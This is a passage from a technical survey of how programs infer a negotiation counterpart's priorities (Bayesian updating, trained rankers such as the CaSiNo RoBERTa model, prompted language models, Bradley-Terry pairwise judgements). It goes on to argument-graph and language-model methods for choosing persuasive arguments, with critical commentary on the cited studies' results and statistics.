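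Many messages also mean little when read alone. "That works for me" is strong evidence when it follows an offer of three packages of water, but only if the reader can see the offer. In principle, a program could account for this by computing the probability of each new message given both the priority order and everything said before it. Multiplying those probabilities gives the exact likelihood of the whole dialogue. Cui and Lin's test scored only the newest message, so it shows that isolated messages are a poor basis for updating, but not whether updating message by message could work with the context included.

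### Is scoring the whole dialogue still Bayesian?

If the score measures how probable the entire dialogue would be under each possible order of priorities, the program can multiply it by the original prior to get a correct posterior at every turn. It has to start from the original prior each time because the dialogue it scores already contains all the earlier evidence.

A model that scores the whole dialogue at each turn will count old messages repeatedly if it multiplies that score by the previous posterior instead of the original prior. Suppose a counterpart says "we need water" in the first message and makes small talk in the next four. The score would favour water by the same amount at all five turns. Multiplying the final score by the original prior gives a probability of 0.42 that water comes first, which is correct under the assumptions of the worked example. Multiplying by the previous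 posterior at each turn gives 0.71, as if the counterpart had made the remark five times.

Cui and Lin's printed formula multiplies by the previous posterior. Elsewhere, they write that the language model, not Bayesian multiplication, combines the evidence over time, which would fit a fresh start at each turn. The teacher has the best Brier score of the methods they tried, so if it does count old messages again, flattening the scores may limit the error.

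They also use "Bayesian" loosely. Their method has a set of hypotheses, a prior, weights that depend on the evidence and a rule for updating, but they don't claim that the weights are true likelihoods. It seems fairer to describe the result as a language model's judgement in the form of a posterior. If the weights were true likelihoods, a negotiator who had met the counterpart before could put that knowledge into the prior and rely on the resulting posterior. Because the weights are compatibility scores, the probabilities can be trusted only as far as they have been accurate on past dialogues, and a negotiator would have to check them again for each new kind of negotiation.

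Cui and Lin ran one such check on Deal-or-No-Deal, the game about books, hats and balls, using only cases in which the counterpart valued all three items differently. The Brier score is normalised differently here, so a uniform guess scores 0.167. Without any examples from the new game, the Bayesian method scored 0.144, or 0.134 when the items were renamed. In the renamed version, it identified the full order after the counterpart's second message 51% of the time, against 18% when the model gave its probabilities directly. With a few examples from the game and the original names, accuracy rose to 60% and the Brier score improved to 0.117.

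## Predicting priorities with trained rankers and prompted models

A program can also predict the counterpart's priority order directly from a partial dialogue, without computing likelihoods or a posterior. Researchers either train a model on negotiations with known priorities, or describe the task to a general-purpose language model and ask for the order. They don't have to specify how people with given priorities talk and concede, because the model has learned this from its training data.

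### A ranker trained on CaSiNo

The ranker that Chawla and colleagues published in 2022 is still the usual baseline for CaSiNo. A small pretrained language model, BERT or RoBERTa, converts each message into 768 numbers that represent its content, with a marker showing which player wrote it. A second network then relates each message only to earlier ones, so the ranker can make a prediction at any point from what a negotiator would have seen by then. The ranker gives food, water and firewood a score between 0 and 1 each, and sorting the scores gives the predicted order of priorities.

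During training, the program compares the items two at a time. For each pair, the item that the counterpart really ranks higher should lead by at least 0.3, which is called the margin. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the amount by which the lead falls short:

loss = max(0, 0.3 − (score of the higher item − score of the lower item))

Suppose the true order is water, food, firewood, and the program scores them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Each item should outscore every lower-priority item by at least 0.3, and the loss is the sum of the shortfalls. Water leads food by 0.2, which adds 0.1 to the loss. Water leads firewood by 0.1, which adds 0.2. Food trails firewood by 0.1, which adds 0.4. The total is 0.7. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would reduce it to zero.

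Chawla and colleagues found that training failed without a margin. With a margin of zero, a program could reach zero loss by giving all three items the same score, without learning to rank them.

Training the program to choose among the six orders as unrelated answers would have given the same loss for swapping the two lower-priority items as for reversing the whole order. The pairwise loss is higher for the reversal. If the program spaces its scores 0.3 apart, the loss is 0.6 for the swap and 2.1 for the reversal.

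### Borrowing data

Each training run used 1,548 dialogues, counting every negotiation twice because the program can take either player's side. That is few for learning how people hint at what they want, so Chawla and colleagues adapted two other sources.

Before negotiating, the CaSiNo players had written down reasons for needing each item. The researchers put two of a player's reasons into a short made-up dialogue and trained the program to rank one item above the other, ignoring the third. They paired the bottom item with each of the other two, but didn't pair the top and middle items because they saw no clear difference between the reasons people gave for them. A listener who hears only reasons may therefore struggle to tell which of a counterpart's top two items matters more.

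The other source of training data was the Deal-or-No-Deal dialogues, with their items renamed at random as campsite items. The researchers used only dialogues with at least four messages and three different item values, which added 4,074 to the training set.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the program predicted the whole order correctly. The last column is the k-penalty average, which gives early predictions the most weight.

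| Training data | After five messages | Early-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| CaSiNo, using only word frequencies | 28.5 | 27.7 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal only | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| CaSiNo only | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| CaSiNo and written reasons | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal | 62.5 | 47.7 |
| All three | 63.6 | 48.7 |

The last five rows use RoBERTa. A program trained on renamed offers and no CaSiNo dialogues was right 45% of the time, so a lot of what it learned about offers carried over to a different game. Adding the renamed offers to all the CaSiNo data raised accuracy by only 3.5 points. Results varied by about 3 points between test sets, so the true gain could be smaller. The renamed offers helped more when CaSiNo data was scarce. A program trained on them and half the CaSiNo dialogues matched one trained on all the CaSiNo dialogues alone.

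The written reasons made almost no difference to RoBERTa, but raised the weaker BERT from 54.0% to 57.2%. RoBERTa may already have encoded facts such as runners' need for water.

On the 100 dialogues that the human expert read, the program got 66% right after five messages, while the expert got 75%. The gap is only nine dialogues, so it only roughly estimates how much the program could improve. The program had particular trouble with long messages in which a player revealed a preference indirectly, in reply to something the other player had said.

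### Why conflict makes prediction easier

The program was more accurate in negotiations with low integrative potential, at 68.8% against 60.3%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to competing players voicing more preferences and offers. The program's internal weights fit this explanation. They averaged 0.30 for messages that stated a preference, 0.27 for offers and 0.08 for everything else, though nobody had labelled the messages for the program.

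The gap may also have a simpler explanation. In CaSiNo, low potential means that both players have the same priority order, so a program that confused one player's remarks with the other's would lose no accuracy in these games but would make mistakes in all the others. Hiding one player's messages and checking whether the gap shrinks would be one way to test this.

### Larger models, trained and prompted

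Prompting a language model requires no labelled negotiations. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this approach, covering four negotiation datasets, including CaSiNo. GPT-4, a 2023 model, inferred a partner's priorities best, while most of the small open models did about as well as a baseline that always gives the most common answer. On the harder questions about which item ranked highest or lowest, GPT-4 averaged 82.5%, GPT-3.5 64% and the open model Vicuna-33B 33%.

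As the models saw more of the dialogue, their answers about the partner improved, but their answers about their own side's priorities got worse. The researchers attribute both trends to the models' tendency to focus on recent text. An agent that relies on one long prompt should therefore restate its own priorities near the end.

In May 2026, Cui and Lin compared the 2022 ranker with Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to predict the priority order from partial CaSiNo dialogues, and Llama-3.3-70B, which they prompted to reason step by step. The trained Llama-3.1-8B is separate from their Bayesian teacher and student. All percentages below are early-weighted averages.

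| Model | Approximate parameters | Test | Whole order | Top item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 70 billion | One set of 150 dialogues, one player's side | 37.3 | 63.0 |
| RoBERTa ranker, all three data sources | 125 million | Five sets, both sides | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 8 billion | Five sets, both sides | 53.8 | 76.2 |

The trained 8B model beat the prompted model, which is about nine times the size, by more than 16 points. A different test set is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and badly formatted answers can't explain it, since the researchers could read 95.7% of the prompted model's replies. On this task, training on a few hundred labelled negotiations clearly helped these models more than extra size did.

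The five-point lead over RoBERTa is harder to interpret. The newer model has 64 times as many parameters, so the lead doesn't show that its training method is better. Cui and Lin acknowledge that the models aren't matched for size. CaSiNo has also been public since 2021, so either Llama model may have been trained on some of its dialogues before the test.

The comparison also doesn't show how well prompting works with better models. Llama-3.3-70B was a weak negotiator even by the standards of 2025. In *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, October 2025), pairs of identical models played a version of Deal-or-No-Deal. On a 100-point scale that combines following the rules with reaching efficient deals, Llama-3.3-70B scored 43.5 in English and Claude 4 scored 90.1, or 94.4 with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5 scored 87.9 with reasoning but only 32.3 without it. These scores don't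 directly measure how well a model infers priorities, but a model that reaches efficient deals this often is probably better than Llama-3.3-70B at learning what its partner wants.

A small model may still be enough when the task is narrow. In *BEDA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a BERT model on only 500 CaSiNo examples, and it reached 74.4% accuracy on 100 test cases. They report that such a compact model was about as accurate as a large language model at a fraction of the cost. The 74.4% is for relations between pairs of items, which are easier to get right than the full order. A program that judged each of the three pairs correctly 74.4% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all three right only 41% of the time.

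Two other studies tested language models in live negotiations. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents inferred a partner's preferences from conversation better than chance, but agents that had been told the preferences formed accurate estimates much faster. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave models separate steps for tracking what the partner wants and for planning. When two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, the extra steps raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 80% to 90% of the greatest possible joint gain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 86%. GPT-5 rose only from 96% to 97%, a difference too small to detect reliably. Pairs of business students averaged 87%.

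The strongest models may therefore already do this tracking without being prompted to. However, PieArena measures the value of the deals, and some of the weaker models' improvement may come from the planning step.

### Asking about two issues at a time

Judging which of two issues matters more to a person may be easier for a language model than ranking all the issues. The negotiating agent in *GENEGO* (2026) turns such pairwise judgements into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for this.

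The Bradley-Terry model gives each issue a positive strength, θ. The probability that issue i wins a comparison with issue j is

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A program could show a language model the dialogue so far and ask it 15 times about each pair of items in the campsite game, varying the wording.

| Comparison | Wins in 15 judgements | Probability with strengths 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
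| Water over food | 10 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Water over firewood | 12 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Food over firewood | 10 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Strengths of 4 for water, 2 for food and 1 for firewood match all three results exactly, so the estimated order is water, food, firewood. Real judgements rarely fit this neatly. When they don't, the program chooses the strengths that make the observed judgements most probable. The strengths show how consistently the language model favours one item over another, so these values don't mean that water is worth four times as much to the counterpart as firewood.

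The method also produces a ranking when the judgements contradict each other. Suppose firewood had beaten water in 9 of the 15 comparisons, with the other results unchanged. Water would usually beat food, food would usually beat firewood, and firewood would usually beat water. Water would have 16 total wins, food 15 and firewood 14. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry order follows total wins, so the estimated order would still be water, food, firewood, but with almost equal strengths.

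To measure confidence in the order, the program can use the bootstrap, which resamples the judgements. For each pair, it draws 15 judgements at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, then refits the model. It does this many times and counts how often the same order comes out. In the table's example, the order water, food, firewood would come out about 86% of the time. With the contradictory judgements, it would come out only about 20% of the time.

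Resampling measures the consistency of the judgements but not their accuracy. If the counterpart tells the fixed-pie lie and the language model treats it as true in every sample, the program will assign high confidence to a wrong estimate. Testing whether confidence predicts accuracy requires comparing the estimates with the true priorities. In *GENEGO*, the estimated order was right 14% of the time when confidence was low and 94% of the time when it was high, so the agent could use low confidence as a signal to ask another question before making an offer.

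*GENEGO* reports that its agent identified the partner's exact priority order on 82% of all turns and the top item on 97%. These figures are much higher than those for the CaSiNo rankers, but they come from a different test and don't give early messages extra weight, so they don't show that the pairwise method is better. The agent averaged 22.0 points per negotiation, against 19.1 for a strong agent that relied on a single prompt. Besides inferring priorities, the *GENEGO* agent kept a record of every offer and followed a tit-for-tat rule that stopped it from going below its walk-away point, and either could account for some of the difference.

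Such a model needs many more comparisons to separate two strengths when they are close, as *Islands of Stability* (2026) notes. Telling a strength of 1.1 from a strength of 1 takes roughly 50 times as many comparisons as telling 2 from 1. If one item wins every comparison, which is likely when a counterpart has talked only about water, its best-fitting strength is infinite. A penalty on extreme strengths, like the one in *DSArena* (2026), keeps the estimate finite. Language models' choices also depend on which option comes first. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) handles this by adding a term for presentation order. A simpler precaution is to ask about each pair in both orders.

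### Choosing a method

Training a model is the best-supported way to predict the order of a party's priorities when several hundred relevant labelled negotiations are available. Few organisations have such data, because it requires a record of what each party really wanted. Dialogues from other sources can replace some of it if the negotiations have a similar structure. Without any data, prompting is the obvious starting point. Kwon and colleagues built ASTRA's partner model this way. A few dozen negotiations with known priorities would still be worth collecting, since they are enough to show whether a prompt does little better than guessing.

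Adding issues causes different problems for each method. A ranker needs only one score per issue, so ten issues are little harder to score than three, but it needs examples to learn about any new issue. Pairwise questions work for issues the program has never seen, but the number of pairs grows from three with three issues to 45 with ten. At 15 judgements a pair, ten issues would take 675 calls to a language model each turn. An explicit update over complete rankings becomes impractical with fewer issues, unless it uses a shortcut such as learning each issue's weight separately.

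Asking a language model for the estimates directly is worth trying when a counterpart may have unusual priorities. In the sports-park negotiation described earlier, from *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), the environmental league fitted none of the Bayesian method's candidate types. GPT-4.1's direct estimates for the league had an average error of 129, compared with 201 for the Bayesian method. For the labour union, the Bayesian method did better, with an error of 120 compared with GPT-4.1's 185.

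Direct estimates worked poorly in bargaining, though. When all six parties used them, they reached a deal that suited everyone in only 32% of runs. That was fewer than with plain prompting and about half as many as with the Bayesian method, even though the Bayesian method had a similar average error. Designers should therefore test a partner model both on its own and inside the agent that will use it.

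An explicit update makes the agent's decisions easier to check and defend, because a reviewer can see which remark or offer changed the probabilities and correct any likelihood that looks wrong. Pairwise judgements are also fairly easy to check, because each one answers a plain question about the dialogue. A trained ranker's scores are harder to use. Training only pushes them at least 0.3 apart in the right order, so although they lie between 0 and 1, a score of 0.9 for water doesn't mean a 90% chance that water comes first. Before using such scores to decide whether a final offer is worth the risk, a negotiator would have to check on past dialogues how often rankings were correct at each size of gap between scores.

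## Choosing arguments from a persuadee's beliefs and concerns

A persuader can use a ranking of the persuadee's concerns much as a negotiator uses a priority order. The persuader also has to consider the persuadee's beliefs, because an argument that addresses an important concern won't work if the persuadee thinks the argument is false.

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) illustrates the difference between beliefs and concerns with two cases. In the first, a student won't join a programme to quit smoking because she is worried about her weight. She may expect to lose too much or to gain too much, and the adviser needs a different reply for each belief, although the concern is the same. In the second, a hospital fundraiser stops a passer-by who is probably a professor. The passer-by would find it equally believable that the hospital funds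 cancer research and that it funds hearing equipment, but probably cares more about research, so the fundraiser should mention the research.

The program estimates the persuadee's beliefs and concerns and uses both to choose arguments from a prepared collection, without generating any text itself.

### The argument graph

The collection takes the form of an argument graph, a set of arguments joined by arrows that show which argument attacks which. Phan Minh Dung proposed this format in 1995. The root of the graph is the persuasion goal, the statement the persuader wants the persuadee to accept. *Comfort or safety?* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2019) includes a graph about commuting whose goal is "You should cycle to work". One objection is that cycling in the city is dangerous, and one reply is that bright clothing makes it much safer. Arguments an odd number of steps from the goal count against it,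 and those an even number of steps away defend it.

To decide whether the program has succeeded, Hadoux and colleagues have it ask people what they think at the end. They don't use the rule from Dung's theory, that an argument is acceptable if other arguments defend it against every attack, because people can remain unconvinced after hearing an answer to everything they said.

The program opens by stating the goal, then shows a menu of objections. The persuadee can choose several, or choose "none apply to me" and say whether they agree with the statement. The program must answer every objection in the first round. After that it may leave some unanswered, and at most two of its replies per turn may be open to further objections. These limits keep the conversation short, since long arguments tend to persuade less.

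### Building the model from a crowd

Hadoux and colleagues built their model for a debate about the £9,000 annual fee that most UK universities then charged students. They made two overlapping graphs, one for keeping the fee and one for abolishing it, and collected the rest of the data from online participants.

| What the program needs | Who supplied it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The researchers | Wrote 146 arguments by hand, using forums and newspapers |
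| Beliefs | 80 people for each of 13 groups of arguments | Rated their agreement from −5 to 5 |
| Concerns that each argument touches | At least 40 people for each group | Chose one to three from a list, such as fairness, education or student finances |
| Rankings of the concerns | 110 people | Ranked the list, took a personality test and answered questions about themselves |

The last three rows required about 1,670 completed questionnaires for a single topic.

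People disagreed about many of the arguments, so an average rating would have been a poor summary. Hadoux and colleagues instead rescaled each argument's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a mixture of beta distributions to them. A beta distribution is a curve over that range that can have a single hump or peaks at both ends. For the argument that everyone should contribute to university education because it benefits the whole economy, the mixture gave 85% of the weight to a hump around 0.5 and 15% to a curve with peaks at 0 and 1. The average belief is about 0.46, which describes neither the people who were sure the argument was right nor those who were sure it was wrong.

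The program matches a new person to the crowd by asking their age, sex, student status and number of children, and giving them a ten-question personality test. For each pair of concerns, a decision tree sorts people by their answers. The tree for the economy and fairness, for example, uses conscientiousness and neuroticism. Each end point of a tree gives the share of similar people in the crowd who ranked one concern above the other. These shares are rough. If a tree splits 110 people into four equal groups, each share comes from about 28 people and could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

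The trees predict only concerns. The program draws belief values from the whole crowd's distribution, so it starts with the same belief model for everyone who debates the same side. The method allows separate distributions for different kinds of people, but that would require more data.

### From beliefs to the value of a dialogue

Formally, the model starts with a probability for every set of arguments that the persuadee might believe together. The belief in argument A is the total probability of the sets that contain it:

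P(A) = Σ P(X), over all sets X that contain A

Suppose there are only two arguments, A and B, and the persuadee believes both with probability 0.3, only A with 0.4, only B with 0.1 and neither with 0.2. Then P(A) is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and P(B) is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A value above 0.5 means the persuadee tends to believe the argument. The larger of the two fee graphs has 119 arguments, which gives about 7 × 10³⁵ possible sets of arguments, so the program stores one number per argument rather than one per set.

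To predict how a dialogue will change these beliefs, the program makes two adjustments.

1. If the persuadee believes at least one attack on an argument, with a value above 0.5, the program multiplies the belief in that argument by (1 − b) for every attack, where b is the initial belief in the attack.
2. It then works back towards the goal from the last arguments in the dialogue. If every attack on an argument has ended at 0.5 or below, the belief in that argument recovers. The new value is r + k(1 − r), where r is the reduced belief and k is the product of (1 − b′) over the attacks, with b′ the final belief in each attack.

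The program also scores how well its replies fit the persuadee's concerns. At each turn, it compares the concerns of the replies it used with any other concerns that the unused replies would have touched. It averages the share of similar people who prefer the unused concern, and subtracts this average from 1. The concern score of a dialogue, C(D), is the mean over the program's turns. The value of the dialogue is

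V(D) = C(D) × final belief in the goal

Because the two parts are multiplied, a dialogue scores badly if either is low.

### Two replies to one objection

Hadoux and Hunter give the example of a doctor who wants a student to take up a sport. The student objects that sports are boring. The doctor could reply that sport will help the student study better or that it will help them make friends.

The numbers are invented. Suppose 70% of similar students care more about a good degree than about their social life, so the concern score is 0.7 for the reply about studying and 0.3 for the reply about friends. The student's initial belief is 0.6 in the goal and 0.7 in the objection. The table compares the replies first when both are equally credible, then when the student doubts that sport helps with studying.

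| Case | Reply | Belief in the reply | Concern score | Final belief in the goal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credibility | Study better | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Equal credibility | Make friends | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Doubts about studying | Study better | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Doubts about studying | Make friends | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

The objection first reduces belief in the goal to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A reply with a belief of 0.8 reduces belief in the objection to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so belief in the goal recovers to 0.18 + 0.86 × 0.82 = 0.89. When the two replies are equally credible, the doctor should talk about studying, because it has the higher concern score. When the student doubts the claim about studying, that reply does not weaken the objection and belief in the goal stays at 0.18, so the doctor should talk about friends, even though the student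 cares less about them.

In the example, the update rule raises belief in the goal from 0.6 to 0.89 after one objection and one good reply, but Hadoux and colleagues say that an argument that has been attacked and defended should end below its starting value. Belief does fall in their own worked example, from 0.8 to 0.71, but only because the calculation departs from the printed rule, which would give 0.88. The rule is also an assumption about how people change their minds, since nobody fitted it to records of people doing so.

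### Searching ahead

A reply that looks good now may invite an objection that the program can't answer well, so the program looks ahead to the end of the conversation using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. It can't check every possible conversation, so it simulates 1,000 of them from the current point. Early simulations try a range of replies, and later ones concentrate on those that have led to high values. The program then makes the most promising reply, waits for the persuadee's real response and searches again from there. Participants waited between half a second and five seconds for each reply.

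The search simulates the persuadee's replies. For each objection on the menu, the program draws a belief from the crowd's distribution and discards the objection if the value is 0.5 or lower. It ranks the rest by belief and by how much the persuadee probably cares about the concerns involved. The reply contains a random number of them, taken from the top of the list, because people don't always say everything they think.

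### The study on university fees

Hadoux and colleagues tested the program on British adults recruited online. Before and after the conversation, each participant used a slider from −3 to 3 to show how far they were for or against abolishing the fee. The program argued for the side opposite to their first answer. The baseline system had the same graphs and menus but chose its replies at random.

| Result | Persuadee model | Random replies |
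|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average movement towards the goal | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the goal | 52% | 49% |
| Moved away from the goal | 41% | 37% |
| Moved at least one point towards the goal | 7% | 8% |
| Conversations with every objection answered | 83% | 65% |
| Average movement in those conversations | 0.165 | 0.203 |

The persuadee model improved the average by 0.023 on a scale six points wide. Hadoux and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are modest, but conclude that their program is better because participants' beliefs changed significantly with it (p = 0.018) and not with the baseline (p = 0.84). This doesn't follow, because they tested each system separately, and a significant result for only one doesn't show that the two differ. The shares of participants whose answers changed are also hard to interpret, because the slider had steps of 0.01 and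 a person trying to repeat an answer would often be slightly off.

Even the full program's small advantage may have come more from answering every objection than from using participants' concerns to choose more persuasive arguments. The random system left at least one objection unanswered in 19% of conversations, compared with 2% for the full program. In conversations where every objection was answered, participants moved further with the random system. If that system had answered every objection as often as the full program did, and its averages for complete and incomplete conversations had stayed the same, its overall average would have been 0.171, slightly above the full program's. This comparison is rough, because participants' own choices partly determined which conversations were complete.

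However, answering everything often failed to persuade participants. The program would have won every complete conversation under Dung's theory, yet 38% of the participants in those conversations moved away from the goal.

### Cycling to work

The earlier study by Hadoux and Hunter used persuadees' concerns but not their beliefs. Their graph had 51 arguments about cycling in the city, and 18 people labelled each argument with one of eight concerns, such as comfort, safety or time. The program chose the available reply that addressed the concerns the persuadee probably ranked highest, without searching ahead.

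The study also shows that concerns are hard to rank. When 49 people compared them two at a time, only 22 had an identifiable top concern or group of top concerns. The other 27 gave too many ties, circular preferences or answers that two concerns couldn't be compared. In the decision trees, personality and demographic information predicted few differences between people. For 17 of the 22 pairs of concerns that the program needed, the prediction was the same for everybody, so most of the program's choices reflected what the crowd cared about.

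Hadoux and Hunter tried the program on commuters who did not walk or cycle. On a scale from −5 to 5, the 50 people who talked to it moved 0.33 towards the goal on average, while the 49 who received random replies moved 0.06 away. Similar shares of the two groups moved towards the goal (26% and 22%), but 12% moved away with the concern-based program, compared with 24% with random replies. Choosing arguments by concern may therefore have helped mainly by avoiding those that put people off.

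The evidence for this is weak. Hadoux and Hunter report a significant difference (p < 0.035), but their test treats the concern-based group's results as exact expected values, which ignores chance variation in that group. An ordinary chi-square test, which allows for chance in both groups, gives a p-value of about 0.27.

### A chatbot that reads free text

The strongest result comes from a simpler program, the chatbot in Chalaguine and Hunter's *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns* (2020). It argued for keeping university fees and let people type their own arguments about them.

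1. It compared the words of the user's message with the arguments in a crowd-sourced graph and found the closest match.
2. A classifier identified the concern in the message. The researchers had grouped topic words into five concerns, so that "loan" and "debt", for example, pointed to student finance.
3. The chatbot replied with a counterargument to the matched argument that addressed the same concern.
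4. If it found no match, or no counterargument on that concern, it used one of seven default arguments.

The baseline chatbot chose its counterarguments at random. Fifty people talked to each version on Facebook and rated their agreement with keeping the fees on a five-point scale before and after. With the concern-based chatbot, 23 people moved towards the goal and one moved away, compared with four and five for the baseline. The average change was 0.62 points for the concern-based version and zero for the baseline. A five-point scale is less sensitive than a slider, so these changes are less likely to be noise.

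The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Chalaguine and Hunter trained the concern classifier partly on conversations with the baseline chatbot, so the baseline had to run first and participants could not have been randomly assigned to the two versions.

This chatbot also replied to the concern the user had just raised, whereas the 2019 and 2021 programs predicted general preferences from personality and demographic information. It may have succeeded mostly by staying on topic. Participants' ratings support this explanation: 31 of 50 found its arguments relevant, compared with 21 for the baseline, while about the same number in each group felt understood. A persuader that can identify a person's current concern may not need to know how they rank a dozen concerns.

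The graph contributed less than the paper's title suggests. It held 1,288 arguments, but in an average conversation the chatbot used five of them, along with all seven default arguments.

### What the method needs

The method's main attraction is that people can inspect it. A reviewer can read every argument before the program uses it, and can trace each choice to an estimated belief, a concern and a predicted preference. The persuadee only has to answer a short questionnaire and choose from menus. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) concluded that systems such as ChatGPT already outperformed argument-based chatbots, but that an argument graph could help explain why a chatbot gave a particular reply.

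But someone has to anticipate what people will say. In the study on university fees, in 15% of the conversations with the full program, the participant at some point disagreed but found no suitable objection on the menu. Letting participants type freely avoids this restriction, but the program may then match a message to the wrong argument. Each new topic also needs a new graph and new ratings. Researchers tried to reduce this work with simple chatbots that asked people for their arguments, as in *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018), but people still had to supply the material.

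### Language models as graph builders

Language models can now do much of the preparation for choosing arguments. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a series of prompts to turn ordinary text into an argument graph. The system lists the claims and reasons, finds the main conclusion, and identifies which statements support or attack it. It then does the same for each of those statements until all of them are in the graph. It also adds premises that the writer left unstated.

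The system also separates two kinds of attack. Suppose someone argues that the lawn is wet, so it rained. A critic can deny that the lawn is wet, or accept that it is but point out that the sprinkler ran overnight. The distinction helps a persuader, who would answer the first attack with evidence about the lawn and the second with a reason to rule out the sprinkler. The fee graphs treated all attacks alike and left out support.

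Pirozelli and colleagues split the work into steps because language models cannot yet reliably produce a consistent graph in one pass. Automatic graphs can also contain arrows that make no sense. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) reports that when a language model labelled the relations in a set of debates by prompting alone, about 18% of the attacks it found were on arguments by the same speaker. Many of these labels were errors caused by superficial wording, though some people do contradict themselves. Using the probabilities that the model assigned to each label reduced the share to 7%. In a persuasion program, a wrong arrow could lead the persuader to argue against its own case, so a person should check the graph before anyone uses it.

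ConcernScope, a tool from *A Platform for Investigating Public Health Content with Efficient Concern Classification* (2025), detects concerns about vaccines in large collections of text. It checks separately for broad categories of concern, such as health risks, and specific claims within them, such as harmful ingredients, so it can find several in one passage. A persuader could use the same approach on a persuadee's messages, without the personality test or the lists of topic words, but would still need to estimate which concern matters most.

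A language model can also let people argue in their own words instead of choosing from a menu of prepared objections. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people debate under formal rules, and GPT-4o classifies each message as a type of move and updates a record of the speaker's commitments. However, a commitment is only something the speaker has said, and they may not believe it.

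*ARGUS* (2026) uses a language model instead of a prepared graph. Before writing, the model describes the audience's values, likely arguments and emotional triggers in ordinary phrases. The system then plans which points to make and whether to rely on logic, emotion or authority for each. The description can cover concerns that researchers didn't list in advance, and a reader can still inspect it. But it isn't based on crowd data, and the test of whether the arguments changed minds used simulated judges playing resistant opponents.

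### A belief network for a simulated persuadee

The recent work closest to the belief model is a simulator described in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). It represents a persuadee as a network of related beliefs. For example, a belief that short videos reduce people's attention span can make someone more likely to accept that social media are making people stupid. The networks are much smaller than the fee graphs, with an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs each, but they also allow one belief to support another. Each simulated persuadee responds most to either logic, emotion or authority.

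At each turn, GPT-5.4 mini splits the persuader's message into claims and estimates which beliefs each claim affects, in which direction and how strongly. A fixed rule then adjusts the probabilities in the network, and the language model writes the persuadee's reply. This avoids having to match each message to a prepared argument.

GPT-5.4 rated how human simulated and real persuadees seemed, based on their conversations and the beliefs they stated after each turn. On a 100-point scale, the network version scored 81, real people scored 80 and an ordinary prompted model scored 65. A model given the network's structure in its prompt, but not the update rule, scored only 64, so the benefit came from making the model follow an explicit procedure for changing its beliefs. The judge was itself a language model, so the scores don't prove that the simulator changes its mind as people do.

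When GPT-5 tried to persuade people in the study, about half of the participants barely changed their beliefs. The rest shifted substantially in the early turns and then moved part of the way back. This suggests that a better update rule would have to reproduce both patterns. A program that measures belief only before and after the conversation, as the fee study did, would miss the point at which its arguments stopped helping.

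## Tracking a persuadee's state with language models

The program that debated university fees started from a crowd's beliefs and used a fixed rule to predict how they would change. A language model can instead estimate from each reply what this particular persuadee now thinks. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) predict how much the persuadee agrees with each likely objection. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* infers the persuadee's desire, then the beliefs behind it, and then chooses a strategy. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a method called PROBE-RPO to train a persuader on simulated persuadees whose state they can measure directly.

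| Design | What it estimates | Where the right answers come from | With a real persuadee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMAP | Agreement with three likely objections | A language model playing the persuadee, which the researchers can question | Available, but trained on a language model's answers |
| Think Thrice Before You Speak | Desire and beliefs | Labels that people corrected, on dialogues that language models wrote | Available |
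| PROBE-RPO | Whether the persuadee feels understood, persuaded and more open | The simulated persuadee's own output probabilities | Not available |

### Predicting agreement with objections

Han and colleagues first released ToMAP in 2025. Its persuader is a language model with 3 billion parameters, and a second language model plays a persuadee who starts out disagreeing. Each model writes three messages. The system prepares for each persuader message in two steps.

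1. The persuader model lists reasons that somebody might give for the opposite view. The system uses three of them.
2. A small separate network reads the conversation and predicts how far the persuadee agrees with each reason, on a five-level scale.

The reasons and predictions then go into the persuader's prompt. In one example, the persuader argues against the office of US vice-president. The prompt lists the persuadee's agreement as 8/8 for the claim that the vice-president supports the president's work, but 4/8 for the claim that the casting vote in the Senate matters. This shows the persuader that the second claim is probably easier to challenge.

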